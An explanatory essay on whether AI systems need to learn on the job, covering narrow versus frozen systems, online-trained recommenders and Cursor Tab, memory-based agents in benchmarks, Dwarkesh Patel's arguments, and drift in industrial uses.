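# Commercial demand for on-the-job learning and the viability of narrow AI

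## What do "narrow", "frozen" and "learning on the job" mean?

A firm that wants software for one job, such as choosing which advertisement to show a customer, can buy a cheap system that does that job and never changes, or one that improves as the firm uses it. Since 2024, a growing number of researchers and commentators have argued that AI systems are less useful than their test scores suggest because they do not learn from the work people give them. If buyers come to expect that kind of learning, single-purpose systems that never change may stop being competitive. This also matters for AI safety, because some safety strategies rely on AI staying narrow.

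How wide a system's knowledge is and whether it keeps learning after release are separate questions, though discussions often conflate them. Cursor Tab, for example, does one job but keeps learning after release. It predicts a programmer's next edit in the Cursor code editor and offers it as a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and that the company trains the model on which suggestions programmers accept. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Those are the company's own figures, and they compare two versions of a product without isolating the effect of the training method.

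### Three separate properties

A narrow system has knowledge and skills that cover only one limited domain. Action limits restrict what a system can do, regardless of its knowledge. For example, a program may be able to read a database but not write to it. A frozen model is one whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's outputs) do not change between releases. A system can have any one of these three properties without the other two.

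Tab is narrow and can only suggest, but it is not frozen. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests whether agents, which are language models that act through software tools, improve over a series of professional assignments. These agents are frozen, because their weights stay fixed throughout, but they are not narrow or tightly limited. The assignments span 89 professional roles, and the agents can reach 1,024 programming interfaces in 19 simulated applications. A trading program that covers a single commodity, retrains every night and can place orders of any size would be narrow without being frozen or limited in its actions. A general chatbot whose developer changes the weights daily would be limited only in its actions if all it could do was return text to a reader.

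"Narrow" has the least clear boundary of the three terms, because a narrow system can include a broad one. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes GR4AD, which selects advertisements for the video platform Kuaishou. It has 0.16 billion parameters and outputs only codes that stand for advertisements, so it could not give legal advice, for example. But the codes come from a fine-tuned version of a general vision-language model about forty times larger.

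### What changes when a system learns

On-the-job learning is lasting improvement from the experience a system gathers in use; the technical literature calls it continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* gives a compact way to write it down:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

θ stands for the model's weights, and s for whatever the system keeps outside them, such as notes, stored cases or reusable procedures. The experience e is what the system can learn from at step n, namely records of actions and their results, corrections, and rewards. U is the procedure that uses this experience to update θ, s, or both.

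For a frozen model the rule reduces to

$$U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_n, s_{n+1})$$

which means that the weights stay put while the outside state can still change. "Frozen" and "learning" are therefore not opposites. A frozen model with a good notebook can learn on the job; a frozen model without one cannot. Four routes by which experience can affect a system differ in what they change and in what is left afterwards.

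| Route | Weights (θ) | State outside the weights (s) | What survives the session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-context learning | Unchanged | Unchanged | Nothing |
| External memory | Unchanged | Changes | Notes, rules or cases that the model can read next time |
| Periodic retraining | Change only at a release | May store data for the next training run | Stored data, and later a new frozen version |
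| Weight update during use | Change while the system is in service | May change as well | The altered weights |

In-context learning is adaptation to material in the current input. For example, when a user pastes in a style guide, the model follows it until the session ends. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, treat persistence as the key distinction for learning after release: extra search or sampling can improve the answer to one query but usually leaves the system unchanged. Requiring persistence also rules out some methods that change the model's weights. In-place TTT, one of eight methods compared in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), adjusts the weights to each input and then resets them, so nothing carries over to the next.

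When a chatbot seems to remember someone, it is usually using external memory. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Anthropic's Claude keeps information from earlier chats in a separate database and consults it much as it would an attached file. External memory can hold raw transcripts, or lessons and procedures that the agent has distilled from them. Google's Titans design is a borderline case because it combines a frozen core model with a small memory module whose weights change in real time. In the exam's notation, such a memory belongs to s if the system retains it, although people can't read it as they would a note.

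Periodic retraining means collecting data from use, training offline, testing the result and releasing a new frozen version. A new release involves learning on the job only if data from use went into its training; otherwise, it is a different product. Jain writes that most providers of language models train on static datasets or pay people to label data, and release a new model every few months.

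Weight updates during use are routine in advertising and recommendation. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trains its advertising models in two phases. A model first works through many months of historical data in a couple of days, typically on 64 to 256 of Google's specialised chips. It then trains only on new data as it arrives, which needs one to four chips, and the system saves a checkpoint periodically, for example every hour. GR4AD's training module sends new parameters to the servers in real time. In the loop described in *Sona Technical Report* (2026), a model trained on a user's action enters service a median of 45 minutes after that action. *CS3* (2026) gives a figure of about 30 minutes for a similar loop and calls the practice widely adopted in industrial recommendation.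 *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), a ByteDance paper, had already objected that standard software kept training and serving apart, so that a model could not use customer feedback in real time.

Tab gives a simple view of what U can look like in this setting. Suppose the company wants a suggestion to appear only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can assign a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward from showing the suggestion is

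$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%. Training then shifts the weights towards whatever earned more reward. (Jain describes the production version as more complicated, since it also takes account of the size of a suggestion.) The method needs records of what the current model did, and every update makes the existing records out of date. That is why the company has to put each new version in front of users so quickly.

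Periodic retraining differs from these updates because the developer freezes and tests each version trained on new data before users get it. Speed alone doesn't separate the two, since a developer could retrain once a month and skip the tests, or retrain every few hours and run automatic ones. But a ten-minute release cycle like Sona's leaves little time for a thorough test.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared memory and weight updates on the same tasks. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small general language model, streams of related tasks, such as repairs to one code repository or faulty queries on one database. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones. With nothing carried over, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Replaying past attempts in its input,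 with the weights fixed, raised this to 49.4%. Adding a weight update raised it to 51.6%. The update was based on reinforcement learning, in which the model makes a batch of attempts and training favours those that beat the batch average.

Mirtaheri and colleagues call the replay in-context learning, but the transcripts persist from task to task, which makes it external memory under the definitions above. Memory produced most of the improvement here, but it also led the agent to look up less and often skip inspecting and verifying the current task, a habit that the weight updates partly corrected. Each stream had only 21 to 44 tasks. Old and new experience must share a model's fixed input capacity, so over months of work that limit could hurt memory more than it did in this experiment.

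### Four combinations, three of them in use

The table puts breadth and learning on separate axes. Its left-hand column covers only systems that retain nothing from use, because a frozen model with a memory can learn.

| | Frozen, no memory | Learns in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Narrow** | AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures | Google's advertising models; GR4AD; Cursor Tab |
| **Broad** | A general language model without memory, such as Qwen3.5-9B in the baseline runs above | The AI worker that Dwarkesh Patel describes (hypothetical) |

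AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts the shape the protein folds into. Running it on a new protein does not change its weights. Patel, a podcaster and essayist, pictures on-the-job learning as something like a new employee, who is of limited use in the first week and picks up the job by doing it. Partial versions exist. The agents in the exam carry notes and skills from one assignment to the next, though even the best of them clears fewer than half of the levels. Mirtaheri and colleagues updated a general model's weights on live tasks in a laboratory. Neither comes close to a worker who can master whatever job it is given.

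Discussions tend to overlook narrow systems that learn on the job. Kuaishou runs one that serves over 400 million users. Although on-the-job learning is hard for a general-purpose worker, companies already use it at very large scale in systems that have one job and a constant supply of clicks and purchases to learn from.

### Catastrophic forgetting and drift

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. A network stores what it has learned across shared weights, so a change that reduces errors on a new task can disturb values on which an old task depended. Researchers described the effect in 1989, and it persists in language models. Hou and colleagues cite a study of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters in which domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as fine-tuning went on, with larger models losing more. Another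 study found that training on a sequence of tasks also eroded safety training. Some of the loss is only apparent, since a model can retain the knowledge and lose the habit of applying it to the task, and that is recoverable. Nor does every update require starting again. Transformer's statement that developers must retrain a model on everything it already learned goes too far: Hou and colleagues report that mixing in a small share of old data, along with an adjusted learning rate, let models of up to 10 billion parameters absorb new text with close to negligible damage. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* measures forgetting by training a model through K stages and averaging, over the stages before the last, the final accuracy on each stage minus the accuracy just after training on it:

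$$\frac{(b_1 - a_1) + (b_2 - a_2) + \dots + (b_{K-1} - a_{K-1})}{K-1}$$

Here $a_k$ is accuracy on stage k just after training on it and $b_k$ is accuracy on it at the very end, so a negative result means forgetting. Forgetting can happen even when the weights are frozen. GEPA, which rewrites a model's instructions without changing its weights, gained almost 40% on financial questions and then lost nearly all of that gain after moving on to biology.

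Drift is change in the world, or in the cases that come in, that makes a frozen model less accurate over time. Kurian and colleagues say Google's models have to keep training because user preferences and advertisers' stock change quickly, whereas the way a given protein folds does not change from one year to the next. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* separates slow trends, such as the gradual change in companies' yearly financial filings, from facts that change suddenly. To follow a slow trend, a model has to keep the patterns that last and ignore the noise of any one year, while a changed fact requires it to replace one belief without altering related ones. To test how models handle changed facts, the researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on facts that had changed, and held back a set of unchanged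 facts to detect damage. With methods that pull a model towards its own earlier answers, the model accumulated knowledge steadily but had trouble dropping outdated facts. Reinforcement learning replaced those facts more effectively but was sensitive to noise in the reward.

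## Is learning on the job what AI lacks to do more useful work?

An advertising model can learn from millions of people who all do the same thing, which is to click or not click. A typical office job offers far less to learn from, often one team and a set of habits that nobody has written down. Patel argues that this is where language models fall short. He has made the case in several essays since June 2025, and it comes down to four steps:

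1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context and correct their own mistakes.
2. Language models can't do this, because what they pick up in a session disappears when it ends or survives only as notes.
3. Developers can't make up for this by training the skills in advance, because no simulator can reproduce many of the jobs.
4. The most useful training data therefore appears only while a model is at work, and current models make no use of it.

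Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel when he appeared on Patel's podcast. Others accept some of the steps and reject the rest.

### What an employee picks up

Patel (2025) writes in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* that he has probably spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast, to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post and write essays with him passage by passage. These short text-in, text-out tasks ought to suit a language model, but he rates the results five out of ten. His human editors became very good by noticing small things about what the audience liked and what interested him. Rewording the instructions never got a model to do the same, so he still hires a person for the transcripts. He therefore thinks that if AI progress had stopped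 in mid-2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared, even with more data on white-collar tasks.

This is one user's experience in one trade, and it may reflect the lack of a suitable product more than a limit on what AI can do. Someone with hundreds of raw transcripts and their edited versions has good material for ordinary fine-tuning, and a small model trained on those pairs might edit new transcripts well enough.

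*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* responds to that suggestion with a conversation from a dinner. A biologist said that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks the researcher missed what makes the biologist valuable. She learned to read this lab's slides in the course of her work, and next week she will learn something else. Nobody would pay for a custom training pipeline for each of these small tasks.

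A narrow classifier would probably do well at the task in the macrophage example. But a job contains a hundred such tasks, they change from day to day, and each classifier costs more to build than it saves. This part of the argument therefore depends on the cost of building classifiers. If a coding agent could label the slides, train a small model and test it in an afternoon, a lab could afford many such models. In June 2025, Patel considered a version of this in which a model turns a user's comments into practice problems and trains on them. He thought it sounded very hard and doubted that it would work across different kinds of tasks.

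### Notes, long inputs and the saxophone

Models do improve within a session. Patel found that a model's suggestions for an essay were bad for the first four paragraphs but became good after he showed it his own rewrite. The model lost that improvement when the session ended.

Patel compares the usual remedy, written notes, to teaching the saxophone through a series of pupils. Each pupil tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next pupil, who has never played, reads the notes and tries. Patel thinks no pupil would ever learn this way, however good the notes became. As a practical example, he says that after Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, condenses a long session into a summary, it often reverses an improvement the two of them had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. In 2026 he repeated the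 analogy in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* and concluded that AIs that can only write themselves notes between sessions won't do whole jobs as competently as people.

The analogy is weak because the saxophone pupils differ from the model in two ways. Playing the saxophone is a physical skill, very little of which can be put into words, and every new pupil in the story is a beginner. A model that reads its predecessor's notes already knows how to program or draft a letter, and needs to learn only what is specific to the firm. Patel allows that summaries may work in software engineering, where nearly everything is text, but expects them to be brittle elsewhere. We can therefore learn something from the analogy about work that is hard to write down, but not how much office work is like that.

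Another reply is to keep everything. If new employees need six months to become productive, a model could hold six months of work in its context window, which is the amount of input it can take in at once. Patel raises this objection himself in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), and his answer is about storage. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word). For Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, these take up 320 kilobytes per token. Training compresses far more heavily. The same model has 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out at

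$$\frac{70\times10^{9}\times 16\ \text{bits}}{15\times10^{12}\ \text{tokens}} \approx 0.075\ \text{bits per token}$$

Reading a token thus takes about 35 million times as much storage as training on one. Reading a work history of a million tokens would take 320 gigabytes for a single user. Patel also thinks compression is useful in itself. People who remember every detail of what they see can have trouble with abstractions, and he suspects that a learner has to discard most of its experience to generalize.

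These numbers are a good argument against keeping everything uncompressed in one ever-growing input, but they don't show that the model's weights have to change. Patel lists several working methods for shrinking the stored results and says that architecture doesn't seem to be the fundamental obstacle. An agent can also leave old material on disk and fetch what it needs, so its costs depend on what it reads today, not on everything it has ever seen.

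### Jobs that nobody can rehearse

AI developers now spend heavily on practice environments, in which a model attempts a task many times and an automatic check rewards the attempts that succeed. In December 2025, Patel described a supply chain of companies that build these environments to teach models skills such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job, teaching them these skills in advance is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close.

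Even a model that learned quickly would benefit from knowing Excel on its first day, because teaching a skill once takes less work than having every customer teach it again. Patel concedes this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but he claims that people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

Patel's June 2026 essay adds an account of which skills this kind of practice can teach. It asks why models have improved more slowly at operating a computer than at programming, although success is easy to check in both. For example, an order history shows whether an item was bought. Patel's answer is that practice must also be repeatable. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a piece of software and have each try to add the same missing feature, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same checkout on its site.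 Developers can build replicas of websites, though this still takes a lot of labour. They can't replicate a court case, an election or a new business. The result arrives once, after months or years, and nobody can rerun the events a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision mattered.

Developers are betting that a model trained on enough varied tasks will be able to learn an unfamiliar job within a single session. Patel calls this an open empirical question. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has remarked that models trained on short inputs may do worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that the bet may fail, but admits that he may be reading too much into it.

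Cost is also part of the obstacle. To build *Continual Learning Exam*, more than 50 professionals wrote assignments around 23,981 real working files and a set of simulated applications. So people can build a simulated office, at least for work done in documents and software, but it will contain only the assignments its designers thought of and won't capture how any one firm differs from the others.

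*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, responds to the worry that automating the economy would take millions of recorded examples of every job, and years or decades to collect them. Forethought accepts that today's algorithms need a great deal of data, but expects AI systems to become extremely good at AI research first, inside a data centre, and then to produce a learning algorithm that needs far fewer examples. Patel had already dismissed a similar idea in December 2025, finding it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have struggled with for most of a century.

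Neither prediction can be tested yet. But Forethought's reply doesn't support the view that models can do without learning on the job, because Forethought predicts that a better learner will arrive and so concedes that the current one is inadequate.

### How a model could learn from its own work

Patel estimated in June 2026 that a laboratory spends 30–50% of its computing power on serving users, and that none of this work improves the model. Yet it is while serving users that a model is used in real organisations and makes the mistakes that matter there. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who is given more and more case studies but is never allowed to take an internship.

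Patel points out that weight updates need a lot of data, and one workplace produces little. Cursor Tab avoids this problem because all its users teach it the same thing. A week in an office may give a person plenty to learn from but still provide far too little data for ordinary training. Patel therefore sees learning on the job and learning from few examples as closely connected problems.

Patel's June 2026 essay discusses two ways round it. One is on-policy self-distillation. Suppose a model has worked with someone for a long session and has built up a useful context c. That model, with c in its input, acts as the teacher. The student is the same model without c. The student attempts a problem x and produces the tokens y, and at each token, training reduces the difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's. In symbols, training lowers

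$$L(\theta)=\sum_t D\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<t}),\ p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid c,\,x,\,y_{<t})\big)$$

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far. The student gradually comes to behave as if it had been through the session.

Self-distillation needs no automatic check of the result, and it gives a signal at every token, while reinforcement learning may give only one reward for a whole attempt. Patel also expects it to make small, targeted changes, which should limit forgetting. It works less well when the student makes an early mistake, because the rest of the attempt then follows a path the teacher would never have taken. Patel mentions a variant in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the mistake onwards. Self-distillation can also make permanent only what the model learned within a session, so it depends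 on the in-context learning that Patel considers insufficient by itself.

Patel's other, more speculative idea, which he calls dreaming, is that the model would build a simulation of the work it has seen and practise in it. He cites EfficientZero, a game-playing system that would probably beat a human novice after each had spent two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one. He says an office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game. His own point about rehearsal also counts against dreaming, because if nobody can build a faithful simulator of a court case, it's not obvious why the model could.

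People close to the problem disagree about how hard it is. In August 2025, as Transformer reports, Amodei said that continual learning was probably one of those problems that are "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel gives even odds that AI will be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person by 2032. In December 2025 he expected some laboratory to release an early version within a year, and thought reaching human level would take another five to ten years. All three treat the ability as worth having and disagree mostly about when it will arrive.

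### Corrections in a simulated bank

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested how much a frozen model can gain from memory alone. They used 97 customer-service tasks from the banking section of τ-bench, a public test for agents. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer, played by another language model with a hidden goal, and makes changes in the bank's database. It has to find the bank's rules by keyword search in about 700 policy documents. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in exactly the right state.

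The agent attempted every task four times under up to three conditions:

- In the baseline, it could search the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts.
- In the verdict condition, it learned after each conversation whether it had succeeded, and wrote a lesson to a memory that started out empty. After a failure it could record only what to avoid, since it didn't know the right answer.
- In the correction condition, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, and wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that".

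All the tasks ran once before any of them ran a second time. The model's weights never changed.

| Model and condition | Average success over four attempts | Tasks solved on the first attempt | Tasks solved at least once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large, baseline | 6.4% | 6 of 97 | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, verdict | 10.3% | 5 of 97 | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, correction | 17.0% | 9 of 97 | 32 of 97 |
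| Claude Sonnet 5, baseline | 24.8% | 22 of 97 | 40 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, correction | 39.7% | 26 of 97 | 62 of 97 |

For Mistral Large, a model that firms can run on their own machines, the verdict alone raised success to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The 95% intervals for both gains exclude zero, though the verdict's interval, 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points, comes close. Corrections raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, from 0.248 to 0.397. The researchers skipped its verdict condition to save money. These averages include the first attempt, when the agents had little or nothing to remember, so they understate the agents' final performance. By the fourth attempt, with corrections, Mistral Large solved 23 tasks and Sonnet 5 solved 48, while the baselines stayed flat.

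The agent gets the same tasks four times, and its instructions required it to copy the correct actions into its rule word for word, including product names and amounts. The memory therefore held the solution to a task that was about to return, which invites the objection that it just stores the answers. Tablan and colleagues give a fair reply to the crudest version of this objection. They say that each conversation with the simulated customer goes differently, so the agent has to recognise the situation before a rule can help, and that a memory built by one model also helped the other.

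On their first attempts at each task, the memory agents were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. Every task had its first run before any had its second, so an agent reaching one of the later tasks already had lessons from most of the others. If those lessons had carried over to new problems, the memory agents should have outperformed the baseline in that first round. Tablan and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to the benchmark, where each task depends on its own rule. Whatever the cause, the experiment measures learning from repeated cases, which make up much of customer service. Patel's editors, by contrast, got better at episodes they had never seen.

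Even with the correction memory, Mistral Large still failed 74 of the 97 tasks on its fourth attempt, although it had seen the correct solution after every earlier failure. After solving a task, it solved the same task on the next attempt 65% of the time, against 61% for the agent without memory. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 83% and 70%, so a stronger model seems to make more reliable use of its notes. Earlier evidence also suggests that these agents lack more than knowledge. Tablan and colleagues cite results in which the benchmark's designers put the crucial documents directly into the prompt, and even the best models reached only about 40%.

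Two more things make the test easier than real work. The feedback is always correct and immediate, whereas customers often complain late, about the wrong thing or not at all. And a correction contains the whole solution, which a busy supervisor won't always write out. Full corrections helped Mistral Large solve 22 of the 84 tasks that it never solved unaided, while one bit of feedback per conversation helped with only 5. In Patel's picture of 2027, a user gives a thumbs up or down at the end of a week's work, which would be even less feedback than one bit per conversation.

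The researchers work for The Memory Company, and the memory system they tested is its product. They ran each condition once. But they have published the data and test software, so others can check the result, and they used a serious baseline, an agent that could already search every policy document.

### Six hundred levels of professional work

*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to the work Patel has in mind, because its assignments build on each other without repeating. It has 120 tasks with five levels each. In one task, the agent works for a team that maintains an older version of a processor design. It first lists which later bug fixes affect the team's chips. At the next level it uses that list to explain why a counter gives wrong readings, and then adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review and writes notices for customers. The agent has to pass each level to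 reach the next, and a submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average.

The researchers tested 17 configurations, each pairing a language model with a harness, the software that runs the model and manages its notes, skills and tools. Each configuration went through the whole series twice. In one run, the agent could submit only once per level. In the other, an agent that failed received feedback on which category of requirement it had missed, but not the specific items, and could revise and resubmit once.

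The best configuration, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, completed 42.2% of levels with one submission and 47.7% with two. Even with two submissions, it finished all five levels in only 28 of the 120 tasks. The second submission helped 16 of the 17 configurations, with a median gain of 5.3 percentage points, but it raised the cost of running Opus 5 from about $411 to $721.

The 5.3-point gain combines several effects, so it doesn't measure how much agents learned. An agent that gets a second try may succeed by luck, or it may use the feedback to fix its current submission and retain nothing. It may also remember the lesson and do better on a later assignment, which is the only one of these effects that counts as learning on the job. Because each pass unlocks the next level, one lucky second try can add several levels to the score.

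A simple calculation shows how much retrying could do by itself. Suppose an agent learns nothing and has a chance q of passing any level it reaches. The share of levels it completes is, on average,

$$\frac{q+q^2+q^3+q^4+q^5}{5}$$

With one try and a 50% chance, this comes to 19%. If a second try were an independent draw, q would rise to 75% and the share to 46%, a gain of more than 26 points without any learning. The real gain was only 5.3 points, which suggests that an agent that fails a level tends to fail it again for the same reason, even after a hint. But it's unclear how much of that gain came from luck, repair or learning, a problem *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges. To isolate what agents retain, one would repeat the run with the same feedback and number of tries, but wipe the agent's memory before each task.

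The paper also reports that, with one submission, the median configuration passed the second level in 50% of the tasks where it had passed the first, and the fifth level in 75% of the tasks where it had passed the fourth. Agents may have been learning as they went along, but only the tasks that suited them were left by the later levels, and the two effects can't be separated in these data.

The choice of harness made a larger difference than feedback did. Six models ran in two harnesses, and with two submissions they averaged 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. A harness includes tools and instructions as well as notes and skills, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of memory alone. But it shows how much better a frozen model can perform when someone improves the software around it. Newer weights improved scores less reliably. Of three successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash,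 the middle one scored highest.

A language model graded all the work and agreed with human graders on 96.9% of checklist items. However, a single misgraded item can fail a submission, and if the disagreements fell at random, more than half of all 27-item checklists would contain at least one. Small differences between configurations therefore mean little. Grading error is less likely to explain the low overall scores. These partly support Patel, because frozen agents with the memory systems of late 2026 could not reliably carry a professional task through five connected assignments.

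### Does slow adoption show that learning is missing?

Firms use AI less than its test scores would suggest, and benchmarks can't settle why. Patel dismisses as an excuse the common explanation that new technology always takes time to spread. He argues that firms hire new people all the time, even though it's hard to tell good candidates from bad ones. An AI worker with human abilities would be easier to take on, he says, because it could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes, and the firm could make copies of one that had proved itself. He also points to revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year in total, and in December 2025 he estimated that the AI laboratories' revenue was about four orders of magnitude below what it would be if their models could do that work.

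The revenue gap is good evidence that models were not replacing knowledge workers wholesale, but it is very little help in explaining why, since unreliable results, poor computer use or unclear legal responsibility would leave the same gap as an inability to learn. Patel's figure also covers only a single point in time. Any revenue growth since then from models with fixed weights counts against the idea that lack of learning was their main limitation.

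Asking managers why their AI projects stalled has a similar weakness, because their answers can't be used to tell whether a tool failed to learn or wasn't capable enough. A manager who sees a tool repeat a mistake will naturally say that it doesn't learn, but a more capable tool might not have made the mistake in the first place. Surveys also tend to reach people whose projects are still running or who like to talk about them, and a company that sells memory software has a reason to find that memory is the problem. To measure the value of retention directly, a better study would give comparable teams in one firm the same model, let half of the agents keep their notes, wipe the others' notes every night, and compare the teams' output after several months.

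### How much useful work needs new weights?

The large laboratories' agents mostly rely on notes. *Continual Learning Exam* describes Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as systems whose developers define the memory and skill procedures in advance, leaving the agent some choice about what to keep. In June 2026, Patel wrote that every successful product with online learning had learned one thing from a very large number of users, and that nobody had yet seen models learn different things for different users through online learning. Leaked code pointed to a forthcoming "dreaming" feature in Claude Code, which he guessed would write text files without changing the model's weights.

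So public evidence points to frozen general models with growing memories, though it doesn't rule out further learning. A laboratory could periodically retrain its models by adding users' transcripts to the training data for its next release, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it. Douglas's forecast for 2026 looks optimistic given the exam's results, though "satisfying" is loose enough that he could dispute this.

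Trying memory before changing a model's weights has practical advantages. Tablan and colleagues write that changing weights requires training infrastructure, risks catastrophic forgetting, and requires a new round of evaluation and safety testing after each update. An owner can also read a rule written in memory and delete it if it's wrong.

Plenty of useful work needs no learning on the job. Someone who wants a contract translated once gains nothing from a translator that will be better next month. Learning matters when cases recur and the right way to handle them depends on the workplace. This was true in the simulated bank, where a frozen model with a memory improved substantially. If "useful" means doing a whole job for months as a good employee would, Patel is probably right that some form of lasting learning is necessary, since no fixed set of instructions covers everything the people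 in a particular workplace will turn out to want.

The further claim that the learning has to change the model's weights is much less certain. It's most plausible for skills that people can't put into words, and for experience too large to search or reread at a reasonable cost. In the comparison by Mirtaheri and colleagues, weight updates added little to replayed attempts, but that test was far shorter than six months in a job. Until someone runs a longer test, a firm that sells a frozen narrow system can reasonably respond to customers who want it to learn by first adding a memory and seeing whether the lessons of the job can be written down.

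## Which narrow jobs require a system that keeps learning?

Some narrow jobs give a system almost nothing new to learn, while in others a model from last week is already worse than one from today. The value of continued learning depends on how fast the cases change and how much of the necessary knowledge is private to one workplace. The owner's ability to get that value depends on whether use produces trustworthy feedback and how much it costs to test each new version.

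### How quickly the cases change

Protein-structure prediction has very little drift. Laboratories keep publishing new structures, so a later model may be better, but the old one stays as accurate as it was. Recommendation is close to the other extreme. Liu and colleagues say that patterns in language and images barely change over centuries, while a user's interests can shift within a minute. They overstate how stable language is, but users' interests do change faster.

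Most industrial jobs fall between needing constant learning and needing none. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review, lists ageing equipment, failing sensors, uneven materials and new process settings among the causes of drift. It also notes that drift can be sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring, which affects how an owner should respond.

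Regular retraining can sometimes handle fast drift without a system that learns while in service. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) tested retraining schedules on data from a batch process for a critical semiconductor material. Without regular retraining, predictions got worse quickly in practically every scenario. More frequent retraining nearly always helped, but a simple fixed schedule was enough, and the paper suggests retraining about every five batches.

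Where nothing shifts, learning may add little. *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Network for Industrial IoT Predictive Maintenance* (2026) compared an adaptive fault detector with fixed thresholds on data from a boiler. It scored both by F1, which combines precision P (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall R (the share of faults caught):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The fixed thresholds had a precision of 0.3225 and a recall of 0.9949, which gives an F1 of about 0.487, the same as the adaptive system's. The paper still rejects them for factory use, partly because two-thirds of their alerts were false. That is a good reason to avoid this detector, but a better frozen one might raise fewer false alerts.

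Drift also costs money only when it affects the cases a system receives. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) therefore measures the cost of using an outdated model on incoming queries. For example, a new kind of casino fraud causes no losses if the fraud-detection model serves only grocery shops.

### Knowledge that exists in only one workplace

*SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes maintenance staff at Bosch who follow standard procedures to which senior engineers have added their own insights. An outside supplier would not have these documents to train on. Even a system with access to them may not use them well. An assistant Bosch had already deployed, which searched the documents before answering, had an average retrieval accuracy of only 61.5%.

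*Living Context Graphs* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about a company's databases and stores learned rules outside the model. The store improved the answers while the model and its surrounding software stayed the same. The useful private knowledge in it was mostly business conventions and did not just repeat the layout of the database. One such convention might be that "active customer" means someone who has bought something in the past 90 days.

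A job can depend heavily on private knowledge without requiring continual learning. A supplier can collect a firm's conventions during installation, write them into the system's settings and then freeze the system. The system has to learn on the job when the conventions keep changing or when nobody can list them in advance, as with the preferences Patel's editors picked up.

The two needs overlap in machine monitoring. *On-Edge Acoustic Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) presents a model that checks the sound of machinery for signs of wear, friction or blockage and adapts on the small device that runs it. The researchers tested it on two devices whose microphones pick up sound differently. Calibration at installation could account for the difference between microphones, but not for how the sound of a healthy machine will change over five years.

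### Whether the feedback can be trusted

Cursor Tab gets almost immediate feedback on whether a programmer wants a suggestion, but a shop may wait days before a customer buys something it recommended. Liu and colleagues handle this delay by storing the details of each recommendation on disk until the customer acts, then combining the details and the action into a training example. Misleading feedback is a worse problem than delay, which is inconvenient but manageable.

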